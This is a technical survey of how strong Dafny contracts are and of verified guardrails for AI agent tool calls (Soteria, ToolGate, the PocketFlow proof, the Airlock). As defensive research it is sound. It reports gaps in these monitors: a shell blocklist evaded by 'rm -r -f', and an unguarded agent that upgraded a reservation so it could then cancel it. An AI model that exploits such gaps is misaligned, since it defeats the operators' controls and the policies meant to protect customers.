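One of the methods takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can manage, and computes the smallest number of rungs that must be added. Its postcondition requires only that the result is at least 0, so a method that always returns 0 meets the same contract. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original returns 462 and the method that always returns 0 is wrong. The contract is weak, although its benchmark had labelled it strong.

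The substitute and the input together form a *certificate of weakness*. To check it, Dafny verifies both implementations against the same contract and then runs both on the input. DafnyCert searches for such certificates automatically. It alters the original code, for example by adding 1 to an expression, swapping the first two elements of a list or replacing the whole body with default values. It keeps the altered programs that still verify, aims to run them and the original on 200 inputs, and looks for an input on which their results differ.

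The crudest alteration, replacing the whole body with default values, exposed 68.7% of the 431 weak contracts in one sample. A program that does no work therefore passes verification for about two thirds of these contracts.

A *certificate of strength* is a small Dafny program that calls the method twice on equal inputs and asserts that the outputs are equal, which Dafny must then prove. Dafny analyses a call using only the method's contract, so the proof must cover any outputs that the contract permits. If the proof succeeds, A(x) contains at most one output, and A(x) is not empty because the method itself meets the contract. To detect vacuous contracts, DafnyCert also tests whether Dafny can derive a contradiction from the precondition. This test can miss some of them because the prover is incomplete.

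Some strong contracts need extra proof steps. In one example, a method returns the sums of neighbouring elements in a sequence, and its contract fixes the length of the result and every element. Dafny fails to prove the two outputs equal because it does not automatically conclude that sequences with the same elements are equal. The certificate supplies the missing assertions, and Dafny checks those too.

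### How often verified contracts are weak

Silva and colleagues applied the technique to 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks. Dafny-Synthesis contains programs that language models wrote for short programming tasks, with labels from human annotators. The other benchmark, from *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026), consists of LeetCode problems in Dafny. Its labels come from prompting a language model for one strong and one weak contract per problem.

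| Source | Methods | Certified strong | Certified weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 167 | 51 |
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 420 | 3,272 |
| Both | 3,910 | 587 | 3,323 |

DafnyCert produced 3,570 of these certificates by itself. Silva and colleagues wrote another four by hand and had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 write the remaining 336 for a total of about $90. Every certificate had to pass the same validator, so nobody has to trust the agent.

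VeriEquivBench includes weak contracts on purpose, so the overall share of weak contracts, 85%, is not an estimate for ordinary software. The contracts labelled strong are a better guide. Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 contracts labelled strong (70.2%) were weak. Even this figure may be too high for contracts in general, since the dataset contains only methods that Dafny verified, and weak contracts are easier to verify. The human labels were much more accurate. They differed from the certificates for 20 of 218 methods, but in 19 of those cases the annotators had called a weak contract strong.

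Weak contracts also occur in serious verified systems, such as IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. Silva and colleagues report that its implementation executed each client request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When other researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the system still verified. A client sending a payment request therefore could not rely on the contract to rule out a duplicate payment.

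A strong contract can still describe the wrong behaviour. For example, one contract in Dafny-Synthesis fixes a unique output that is not the one the task asks for. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a benchmark of 250 Dafny specifications built with help from language models. A review against the original problem statements found 14 specifications that did not match, which the authors then corrected. Comparing a contract with its own implementation cannot reveal such errors, because the intended behaviour appears in neither.

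### Why chaining needs less than a unique output

A strong contract lets us prove the precondition of any next step that actually works. If the next precondition P₂ holds after every run of the method from its allowed inputs, then the contract implies P₂, because it permits only the outputs of those runs. So for any set of allowed inputs, a strong contract determines the strongest postcondition.

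A chain only requires that P₂ be true of every output in A(x), for every input x that the method may receive. If the step after the ladder method only reserves an array with one place per new rung, it needs a non-negative number, so "result ≥ 0" is sufficient. If the next step installs that many rungs and must leave a climbable ladder, the same contract is too weak.

A certificate of weakness can help the verifier decide which situation applies. The verifier evaluates P₂ on the output of the substitute implementation. If P₂ is false, the contract cannot support the chain, and the input and output are a counterexample. If P₂ is true, the chain may fail on another output that the contract permits, so the verifier still has to prove the implication.

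Fixing a unique output can be undesirable. Take a search method whose contract requires it to return the position of a value x in a sorted array, or −1 if x is absent. In the array 1, 4, 4, 6, the value 4 occurs at positions 1 and 2 (counting from 0). A binary search can return 2, while a search from the left returns 1. The contract allows both, so it is weak by Silva and colleagues' definition. But it is sufficient for a caller that needs the position of any one copy of x, and the method's author can switch algorithms without breaking any caller's proof.

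Some steps have no strong contract. If a model of the backup example leaves out ok, copying can end with n = 1 or n = 2 from the same starting state, so a true postcondition must allow both. Silva and colleagues exclude randomised algorithms for a similar reason.

A strong contract may also be awkward to use. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo et al., 2026) compares two contracts for a method that counts the distinct elements of a sorted array. An expert defined the result as the size of the set of elements. Claude Opus 4.5 defined it with a recursive function that adds 1 whenever an element of the array differs from its neighbour. Both contracts specify the same result. But if the next step's precondition mentions the size of the set, a caller using Claude's contract probably needs an additional proof by induction that the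 two definitions agree before the steps can be chained.

### Calling a function twice

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAgent*, use a test much like the certificate of strength while a contract is still under construction. Their system writes contracts for C programs with four language-model agents, which plan the contracts, write them, repair those that fail verification, and criticise those that pass. The critic can ask the verifier to check the following program, where f is the function in question:

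```
m := f(x);
n := f(x);
assert m = n
```

The verifier has only f's contract to work with, so a successful proof means that the contract determines the return value.

This test covers less than DafnyCert's because it compares only return values. A C function that swaps two array elements returns nothing, so the test can't detect that its contract is vague. The test can also fail for an exact contract if the second call starts from memory the first call changed. For example, if a function adds 1 to a stored counter and returns the new value, two calls starting from 0 return 1 and then 2. DafnyCert avoids both problems by giving each call its own copy of the data and comparing the final states as well as the return values.

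In either system, a failed proof can mean that the contract is too weak or that the verifier needs more proof steps. Of DafnyCert's 587 strong contracts, 72 failed the equality check until someone supplied more steps, and 59 of those needed a new lemma with a recursive proof. A tool that treated every failure as proof of weakness would have misjudged all 72. Ma and colleagues treat a failure as evidence of weakness rather than proof, and pass the verifier's counterexample to the critic to help it identify what is missing.

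SpecAgent includes the critic because a weak contract often causes verification to fail somewhere else. Suppose a function calls another whose postcondition is true but vague. The caller's postcondition then fails to verify, and the verifier reports the failure at the caller. A system that repairs only the reported location can rewrite the caller's contract repeatedly without success. SpecAgent can instead strengthen the called function's contract.

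Ma and colleagues measured the strength of generated contracts for 50 C programs by counting how many clauses in the reference contracts had a generated counterpart that was at least as strong. Adding the critic raised this share from 82.1% to 89.0% with DeepSeek-V4 and from 76.2% to 82.8% with GPT-5. The critic also uses its own judgement and triggers further rounds of work, so the gain can't be credited to the double call alone. In a separate comparison, the complete system proved 604 of 811 target properties, and OpenAI's general coding agent Codex proved 523.

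### Test assertions

Ordinary test cases can expose weak contracts too, if the verifier checks them without running the code. In Faria and colleagues' 110 Dafny programs, a test calls a method on a specific input and asserts something about the result, which Dafny has to prove from the contract alone. The Abs method discussed earlier failed such a test because its contract did not imply that Abs(3) is 3.

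In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a contract for a linear search. Under the contract, a result of −1 meant that the value was absent, and a result of 0 or more had to be a position where the value occurs. But the contract did not rule out a result of −2. The method's body verified, yet none of the tests did. Adding the requirement that the result be at least −1 and less than the length of the array repaired the contract.

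Another contract the model wrote was too strong because it added that the result is always the first position at which the value occurs. The code did return the first position, but the task did not require it. To catch such contracts, Faria and colleagues include assertions that should *fail*. In the array 3, 2, 1, 3, the value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3, so a contract that follows the task should not allow Dafny to prove that a search for 3 returns 0. If Dafny does prove it, the contract is too strong.

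The same technique detects preconditions that are weaker than the task description. These matter less for chaining. One generated contract omitted the requirement that an array be non-empty, but Dafny had proved that the code handled empty arrays safely, so the contract was easier for a caller to meet.

Faria and colleagues looked at 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, excluding syntax errors and time-outs. In 7 of them, the body passed verification and only the tests revealed that a postcondition was weak or missing. Without the tests, those 7 attempts would have counted as successes. Of the final contracts for the 110 programs, 106 were logically equivalent to the experts' versions.

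Tests on specific inputs don't cover other inputs, so a contract could pass them by listing the right answers for the tested arrays and specifying nothing for the rest. When the next step in a chain is already known, a better test takes an arbitrary input that satisfies the first method's precondition, calls that method, and asserts the second method's precondition. If Dafny proves the assertion, the two contracts can be chained for every permitted input. This test checks the implication in Hoare's rule of composition.

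### DafnyCOMP

DafnyCOMP, the benchmark from *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tests whether language models can restore the contracts for chains of functions. Xu and colleagues built the chains by joining functions from Python solutions to LeetCode problems, using functions with one input, one output and fairly complicated control flow. After type checks and unit tests, 1,200 programs remained. Claude Sonnet 4 then translated these into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections based on the verifier's messages. This produced 564 verified programs, of which the September 2025 preprint uses 300.

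Besides preconditions and postconditions, the missing clauses included frame conditions and the expressions that show termination. The best results after eight attempts per program were:

| Model | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.00% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 1.00% |
| o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.67% each |
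| GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.33% each |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B | 0% each |

The preprint gives the average as 3.69%, but the 13 results listed here average about 1.3%. Xu and colleagues report verification rates of more than 58% on earlier benchmarks of single functions.

Of 900 classified failures from three model families, 39.2% involved fragile specifications. In a typical case, a function called digitSum correctly adds up the digits of a number, but its contract omits that the result is at least 0, a postcondition that is nearly useless for the ladder. The next function in the chain requires a non-negative input, so the chain fails.

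In another 21.7% of failures, the code and its annotations contradicted each other. One model generated the assertion 0 ≥ 1. A further 14.1% came from faulty induction, such as loop invariants that the loop does not preserve. The remaining 25% were time-outs, syntax errors and other problems.

The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has 400 programs, of which 300 are chains and 100 have calls that branch and rejoin without forming loops. Xu and colleagues report that the best model verified 2% of the chains after eight attempts, down from 7% in the preprint, and that most models stayed below 1%. The percentages evidently depend on details of the evaluation, but in both versions, models that did moderately well on single functions almost always failed on chains.

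The preprint attributes this to the architecture of language models. Its own construction process casts doubt on this explanation.

Claude Sonnet 4 had produced verified contracts for all 300 programs when it could use the verifier's messages to correct its work, but it restored them for only 3.33% of the programs without those messages. The two tasks also differed in that the model wrote the code during construction, and Xu and colleagues kept only its successes. Still, the contrast suggests that missing feedback explains a good part of the failures.

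Faria and colleagues measured the effect of feedback directly, although mostly on programs with a single main method. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51.8% of their programs in five independent attempts and 90.0% in five attempts when it received the verifier's errors after each failure. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 98.2% within eight attempts. Both models are newer than any in the DafnyCOMP preprint.

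DafnyCOMP's score also does not measure how informative the contracts are. A program counts as solved when Dafny accepts it, which requires the contracts to support one another and the code but not to determine the functions' outputs.

### VERDICT

In *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiate contracts across a large C program. A function call is one step in its caller's sequence, so the caller's contract has to fit that of the called function, the *callee*. *VERDICT* distinguishes three ways this can fail. In its example, `main` calls `reverse` to reverse an array, and `reverse` calls `swap` to exchange two elements at a time.

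| Conflict | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The callee's postcondition is too weak | reverse promises nothing about the array, so main cannot prove that 1, 2, 3 has become 3, 2, 1 | reverse strengthens its postcondition |
| The callee's precondition is too strong | swap needlessly requires that the first position is not before the second | swap drops the requirement |
| The caller's precondition is too weak | reverse requires a length of at least 0, but not that the memory for the array exists | reverse strengthens its precondition, and main has to meet it |

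Earlier systems usually finish callees' contracts before starting on the callers, so a callee's contract can't be improved when a caller needs a better one. VERDICT instead gives every function its own agent, and only that agent may change the function's contract. All the agents can start at once, because an agent whose callee has no contract yet reads the callee's code and assumes one.

Two kinds of message then resolve the differences. A caller's agent sends a *demand* to request a stronger postcondition or a weaker precondition from a callee, after verifying that the requested property would be enough. The callee's agent adds the property only if it can prove it. A *supply* message goes from a callee to its callers whenever the callee publishes a new contract, and the callers then recheck their own proofs.

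One message can lead to others, both to the functions that a function calls and to those that call it. If main needs a full description of the reversed array, reverse may have to request a frame condition from swap, guaranteeing that swap changes only two elements. Reverse may also have to strengthen its own precondition, in which case main receives a supply message and has to prove that it meets the new requirement. To ensure that the process ends, Lin and colleagues limit each agent to 24 rounds. If all the agents finish with no open proofs or messages, the program's properties hold whenever the preconditions of its entry functions are met.

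Demands matter mainly when calls are deeply nested. In a single run with Claude Opus 4.5 on two modules with call chains of 8 and 10 levels, VERDICT proved 99.7% of the contract goals. Without demands, it proved 81%. On four programs with at most 4 levels, removing demands made hardly any difference.

The main comparison covers 15 programs. The largest is a parser for X.509 certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. It has 210 functions, call chains of up to 16 levels and 20,423 lines in the form that the verifier processes. The new system is compared with Preguss and SpecSyn, two earlier systems that work from callees to callers. All three systems used Claude Opus 4.5.

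| Programs | System | Runtime-error goals proved | Contract goals proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 15 | VERDICT | 99.9% | 94.5% | 12 min |
| all 15 | Preguss | 89.8% | 75.3% | 25 min |
| all 15 | SpecSyn | 72.5% | 84.7% | 81 min |
| full parser | VERDICT | 100% | 90.6% | 339 min |
| full parser | Preguss | 58.3% | 59.6% | 4,209 min |
| full parser | SpecSyn | 23.5% | 45.8% | 1,063 min |

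The times for all 15 programs are geometric means per program. Ma and colleagues report that experts needed five months to write contracts for the parser and verify it by hand.

The 100% for the parser needs qualification, because a runtime-error goal is secure only if every contract its proof relies on is also proved, and 9.4% of the contract goals remained open. Lin and colleagues therefore claim a "near-complete" absence of runtime errors for the parser. The result also depends on the preconditions of the entry functions. Agents can resolve the third kind of conflict by passing a requirement up to a function's callers. In the extreme case, a function could end up with a precondition that no input satisfies, which would make its contract vacuously true. Somebody therefore has to check that real callers can meet the entry functions' preconditions.

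A program without runtime errors never does things like access invalid memory or divide by zero. This is valuable in a parser that reads untrusted files, but it is much weaker than full correctness. A parser that rejects every certificate, or accepts every one, can be free of runtime errors. A proof of memory safety may only need a function that reads a length field to guarantee that the length fits inside the buffer, but a proof that the parser extracts the right data needs the function to guarantee that the length is the one encoded in the file.

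## Contracts around an AI agent's tool calls

When one function of a C program calls another, a verifier can read the code of both, but a gatekeeper that checks an AI agent's tool calls often has no code for the tools, such as booking systems, payment services and file editors. It has to rely on a contract or the tool's returned result to determine a call's effect. It can use the contracts to prove a whole plan correct before the first call runs, as *Soteria* does, or to check each call when the agent proposes it, as *ToolGate* does.

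### Proving a plan before it runs

In Soteria, a language model writes a plan and Dafny verifies it. Every tool has a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. For example, a payment tool's contract may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number.

The plan is a *guarded transition system*, a graph whose nodes are stages of the task. Each edge performs at most one action, such as a tool call, and can have a *guard*, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the agent may take the edge. The following plan cancels an airline reservation if the customer made it within the last 24 hours:

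| Stage | Action | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| look up | resv := Get-Resv(rid) | check age |
| check age | hrs := Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time) | check rules |
| check rules | none | cancel if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise refuse |
| cancel | res := Cancel-Resv(rid, reason) | done |

Here rid is the reservation's number and resv.ts is the time of booking. The plan ends at "done" or "refuse".

For each stage s, Soteria calculates a *symbolic state* Σ(s), an assertion that holds for all values the plan's variables can have at that stage. Crossing an edge adds the guard and the postcondition of the tool. If several edges lead to the same stage, Soteria joins their assertions with "or". This is the strongest-postcondition calculation, except that a contract takes the place of the tool's code. Leaving aside what is known about the inputs, the cancellation plan gives:

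| Stage | Symbolic state |
|---|---|
| check age | postcondition of Get-Resv |
| check rules | postconditions of Get-Resv and Hours-Diff |
| cancel | postconditions of Get-Resv and Hours-Diff, and hrs ≤ 24 |

If an edge from stage s has guard g and calls tool a with arguments v, Dafny has to prove that

Σ(s) and g together imply Pₐ(v),

where Pₐ is the tool's precondition. This is the implication in the rule of composition, with everything learned since the start of the plan in place of the last postcondition alone. Facts about a plan variable survive from stage to stage because only the plan can assign to it.

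A false assertion implies everything, so a stage that no run can reach would pass this check whatever its tool requires. Soteria therefore also checks that each symbolic state holds for some values of the variables. It then checks that there is always at least one true guard, so that the plan cannot get stuck. The guards hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24 pass because they cover every value of hrs. Soteria rejects plans with loops, so it never has to find a loop invariant.

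### Turning a rule about order into an assertion

The airline's policy requires the agent to call a tool named No-Flown before cancelling, to check that the customer has not taken any of the flights. The cancellation plan breaks this policy by omitting the call. Checking the contract for Cancel-Resv would not catch the omission, because the contract covers only that tool's inputs and outputs. The booking system does not enforce the rule either, so it would carry out the cancellation.

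Since the rule concerns earlier calls, the state has to include a record of them, called a *history variable*. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017), a paper on a language for specifying systems, explains that if such a variable records when actions occurred, an invariant can express the requirement that one kind of action come before another. The real system does not have to implement the variable, which can exist purely for the proof.

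Soteria adds a step counter and a log for every tool that a rule mentions. Each log entry contains the step number, the inputs and the result. The rule about flown flights becomes:

for every entry c in the Cancel-Resv log, there is an entry f in the No-Flown log with f.step < c.step, f.rid = c.rid and f.result = true.

Dafny has to prove the assertion at both of the plan's endpoints, "refuse" and "done". On the path to "refuse", the cancellation log is empty, so the assertion is true. On the path to "done", Get-Resv runs at step 0, Hours-Diff at step 1 and Cancel-Resv at step 2. This leaves one entry in the cancellation log and none in the No-Flown log, so the assertion is false. Soteria rejects the plan before any tool runs and reports the failed rule to the language model.

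The repair needs both a call to No-Flown, which may return false, and a guard that allows the cancellation only if the result is true.

Checking the assertion at the end of the plan is enough. If the agent cancelled at step 2 and called No-Flown at step 3, the step number in the log entry would be too high and the assertion would still be false. Checking at the end also covers duties that arise later, such as reading a file back after writing it.

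Soteria records which tools' results contributed to each variable so that it can check rules about where data comes from. One such rule requires the amount of a refund to come from a lookup of the reservation. The record can show that the amount depends on the lookup, but not that the amount is correct, since a refund of twice the fare would also depend on the lookup.

The log assertion guarantees only that No-Flown returned true at an earlier step, not that no flight has been flown when the cancellation runs. If the first flight departs while the agent waits for the customer to confirm, the log does not change and the cancellation still satisfies the rule. Soteria's contracts cover inputs and outputs, not the current contents of the airline's database, so its proof does not address whether No-Flown's result is still true when the cancellation runs.

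### What the verified plans achieved

Proving something about a plan does not force the agent to follow the plan, so Soteria also monitors each tool call. Before a call runs, the monitor adds it to the actual history, evaluates the rules and blocks the call if it would break one. After the call, the monitor checks the tool's postcondition. If the postcondition is false, Soteria stops the run, because a wrong contract invalidates the proof of the plan.

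Soteria's developers tested it on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon that involve files, documents and a terminal. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of them older than today's best models. With Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four in these tests, the results were:

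| Benchmark | No guardrail: completed | No guardrail: completed without violations | Best of three existing guardrails: completed without violations | Soteria: completed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

No run with Soteria broke a rule, whichever model was used. This largely follows from the design, since the monitor enforces the same formulas that the experiment uses to count violations. The result confirms that the monitor works, but it cannot show whether any rules are missing.

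*Soteria* concludes that safety and task completion need not conflict. The customer-service results support this, but on Toolathlon two of the four models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than with no guardrail. Opus 4.6's completion rate fell from 30.2% to 18.6%.

An experiment on the airline tasks shows how much each part contributes:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
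|---|---|---|---|---|
| unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| the same, with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Success here means completing the task without a violation. Verifying the plan by itself prevented few violations, and only the monitor prevented them all. The plan's main use may be to show a blocked agent what it can do instead.

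The benefit over a monitor alone is less certain. In five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria succeeded in 50.8% of airline tasks on average, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, an existing monitor without plans. The confidence intervals overlapped.

The sub-plans apply the rule of composition on a larger scale. A sub-plan covers a standard procedure such as a refund and has its own verified contract, so a larger plan can call it like a tool. With sub-plans, Soteria fully verified 65 of 68 plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

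A language model drafted the contracts and rules from the policy documents. The developers then inspected every draft, wrote missing rules and compared the result with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules in total. The developers also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so a first attempt at formalising a new company's policy would probably be less complete.

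### Checking each call as it comes

ToolGate keeps a *trusted symbolic state*, a table of typed entries that records what the system currently accepts as true. If a user asks about today's weather in New York, the table starts with the question, the location and the date. ToolGate doesn't plan tool calls in advance. When the language model needs a tool, ToolGate retrieves ten candidates, ranks them and skips those whose preconditions are false in the table. It runs one of the remaining tools and adds the result to the table only if the tool's postcondition is true.

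In the weather example, the first tool returns a temperature of 72 degrees and the condition "sunny". The tool's postcondition also requires humidity, so ToolGate discards the result, leaves the table unchanged and tries another tool, which returns all three values.

This works for tools that only read information. A tool that changes something has already run by the time ToolGate checks its postcondition, so it may have had an effect even if the check fails. Suppose a booking tool reserves a seat but leaves the confirmation number out of its reply. ToolGate discards the reply and tries the next booking tool, whose precondition still holds because the table hasn't changed, so the customer can end up with two seats. Stopping the run, as Soteria does, is safer. A contract could also include a separate postcondition for failed calls.

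The table can also go out of date. In *ToolGate*'s examples, updates only add entries, so a fact stays in the table even after it becomes false. The paper mentions changing data as a limitation of its mostly static tests.

With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed an average of 57.0% of tasks in three areas of MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects models to real tool servers. The best alternative completed 51.5%. ToolGate's score fell to 52.5% without precondition checks, 46.2% without postcondition checks, and 37.6% without either. The contracts rejected 29.4% of calls. Many of the rejected calls contained invented values, such as file identifiers that did not exist, or produced empty results.

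These scores measure whether the agent completed its task. None of the experiments counted harmful actions or policy violations. The "logical safety" that *ToolGate* claims means that only results that passed their checks can change the table, and it depends on the contracts being correct.

### Preconditions that nobody wrote down

Many tool calls rely on assumptions that appear in no contract. A coding agent that runs `python reproduce.py` assumes that the file exists in the current folder. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,801 tool calls from 4,398 recorded runs and found that 9,595 calls depended on a false assumption about the workspace. More than 85% of these concerned files or the packages and names available in Python.

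Their detector extracts such assumptions from a proposed action and tests them without changing anything. For example, if a script imports DVC from the package dvc, the detector checks that the package exists and provides something called DVC. Of 2,508 labelled actions, 1,401 had a false assumption. The detector caught 1,011 of these and raised 64 false alarms. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, whereas the language models that Shan and colleagues tried as judges took more than 14 seconds and were less accurate.

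On 79 tasks in which the detector had found a problem, blocking the faulty call and asking for another reduced the agent's running time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, but the number of tasks it solved stayed at 48.

Since the detector observes the workspace before each action, it does not depend on the postcondition of an earlier step. But an action that passes may still have a false precondition, because the detector lets an action through if a check is inconclusive and skips assumptions it cannot work out from the command. This default suits coding agents, because a call that refers to a missing file usually produces only an error. A gatekeeper for deletions should block the action in both cases. It must also check more than whether a file exists, because an agent can delete the wrong backup even when it is right that the file exists.

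### One proof for every action

One can also verify the program that carries out the agent's requests, rather than a plan or a single call. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Its Dafny proof represents the language model as a procedure with no body, so the proof must hold for any action of the permitted type that the model might return.

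The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on a fixed list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Each rule becomes an assertion about the framework's record of what has happened. Dafny proves that every possible action preserves these assertions, so they hold throughout any run, even if the model's outputs are adversarial. A verdict of "safe" here therefore means that an inductive invariant still holds.

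The policy restricts which tools the agent may call but does not describe what they do. If the policy allows `delete`, the agent can delete twice in a row without violating it, even when the second deletion removes the last backup. To prevent this, the framework's state would need to include something like the deletion counter.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. Moon and Varshney warn that if the interface includes a general shell command, the guarantee is only as good as the restrictions on that command. Such restrictions are hard to get right. One of Soteria's rules for Toolathlon blocks commands that contain "rm -rf" or one of three similar strings, but `rm -r -f data` deletes a folder without containing any of the four.

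Language models wrote the specification and proof for PocketFlow, and in one experiment they produced a safety rule that was vacuously true. The template for safety rules did not fit an agent that retrieved documents, and a model that could see the agent's code left the relevant field empty, so the rule had nothing to apply to. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three automatic quality tests. When Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property, the model used an existing field of the template to represent the retrieval, and the rule was no longer vacuous.

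The system in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* allows richer rules but requires a new proof for every call. In its main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The contract allows the agent to commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A trusted program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove for each call from these clauses, models of the tools, and the information the agent can see. If the agent has already committed €900, it can prove that a €1,000 booking stays within the budget, but no such proof exists for a €1,200 booking.

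The clauses must hold during each call as well as before and after it. This rules out a tool that deletes the old backup before writing a new one, provided that the tool's model includes the state between those two steps. But obeying the clauses does not ensure that the agent can finish its task. An agent that spends €1,900 on the first night has broken no clause, but may be unable to afford the other two nights.

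### What remains trusted

A proof about a plan or a call can be only as reliable as the tool contracts it uses. In *SkillSpec*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared the declared and actual behaviour of agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. One skill contains a function that is supposed to join several audio files into one, but it also deletes the originals. A contract based on the description would omit the deletion, so a plan that later used the originals could pass verification. Checking the return value would not reveal the deletion, because the function returns only whether the joining succeeded.

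Manual review confirmed 763 defects of various kinds in 239 of 515 skills. Of the defects the detector reported after testing them in a sandbox, 61.2% were real, so people still have to check its reports.

Contracts also depend on tools reporting accurately. If No-Flown returns true because its data are out of date, the agent can follow every rule and still cancel a partly used reservation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* separates this dependence from the agent's duties. In its refund example, the contract *assumes* that a policy service provides valid authorisation information, and *guarantees* that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service gives the wrong limit, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

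Finally, somebody has to trust that the formal policy is complete, and two of Soteria's airline rules show how it can have a gap. The written policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula allows either amount, and another requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed. Together they permit $100 per passenger for a delay, which would count as compliant in the experiment.

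A sequence of permitted steps can also defeat the purpose of a rule, and tests of contract strength do not find such gaps. In one run without a guardrail, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. *Soteria* calls this a workaround that the policy does not allow. The formulas require only that *some* earlier lookup showed business class, so they appear to allow the workaround if the agent checks the flown status and looks up the reservation again after the upgrade.

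### A checklist for an action certificate

A certificate for one action should give the next verifier six things. The test restore in the backup plan serves as an example, with the imperfect test that wrongly passes an unreadable file with probability at most 0.05:

| Item | Content for the test restore |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | n ≥ 1, and if ok then n = 2 |
| Guaranteed facts | n = 2 if the run continues |
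| Frame condition | the test changes neither n nor ok |
| What must stay stable | n ≥ 2, until the deletion starts |
| Expiry | when the lock on the backups ends, or after one deletion |
| Failure bound | 0.05 |

The assumptions, guaranteed facts and failure bound form a triple with a probability attached. In the audio example, an accurate frame condition would have listed the input files among what the function may modify.

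Stability and expiry matter because time passes between issuing a certificate and using it. In a test reported in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one session read a protected file and asked for approval to write to it. Another session then changed the file. The approval was still valid. The system rechecked the user, path and permission but not the file's version, so the write destroyed the newer contents.

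Comparing versions would have prevented this, but a version check also flags harmless changes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an audit note added to a data snapshot that an agent is about to promote. The certificate should therefore name the fact that must stay true rather than the version.

Expiry is most useful for permissions, because whoever grants a permission can withdraw it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports a test in which an agent framework without additional protection carried out all 14 writes, although eight were no longer authorised. *CONTINUITY* (2026) proposes a design in which the component that performs an action rechecks the current state and uses up a one-time code before the action takes effect, so a permit for one deletion cannot authorise two.

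It also helps to record how firmly each item is enforced. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes constraints that appear only in a prompt, those that code checks, and those that an agent lacks the capability to violate. The frame condition "Do not touch the other backups" is weak if it is only an instruction to the model, and much stronger if the agent has no access to those files.

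The systems discussed here supply the following items:

| Item | Soteria | ToolGate | StateMirror | PocketFlow proof | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | tool preconditions and required earlier calls | tool preconditions | those it can extract from the action | the invariant holds beforehand | the clauses hold beforehand |
| Guaranteed facts | tool postconditions and rules about the history | results that pass their checks | none | the invariant | the clauses, during and after the call |
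| Frame condition | for plan variables | for table entries | none | for the framework's own state | as far as the tool models give one |
| Stability | no | no | no, but it checks just before the call | no | yes, for the clauses between calls |
| Expiry | no | no | no | limit on steps | deadline for the whole contract |
| Failure bound | no | no | no | no | no |

The entries for expiry are generous, because a verifier cannot determine from the step limit or the deadline how long a particular fact remains reliable. StateMirror's measured error rates are averages over a set of test actions, so they are not failure bounds.

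The airline could fix the stability problem in the cancellation plan by having Cancel-Resv check the flown status itself and cancel only if no flight has been flown, all in one indivisible step. The condition would then be part of the tool's contract, and the agent would no longer have to rely on an earlier answer from No-Flown.
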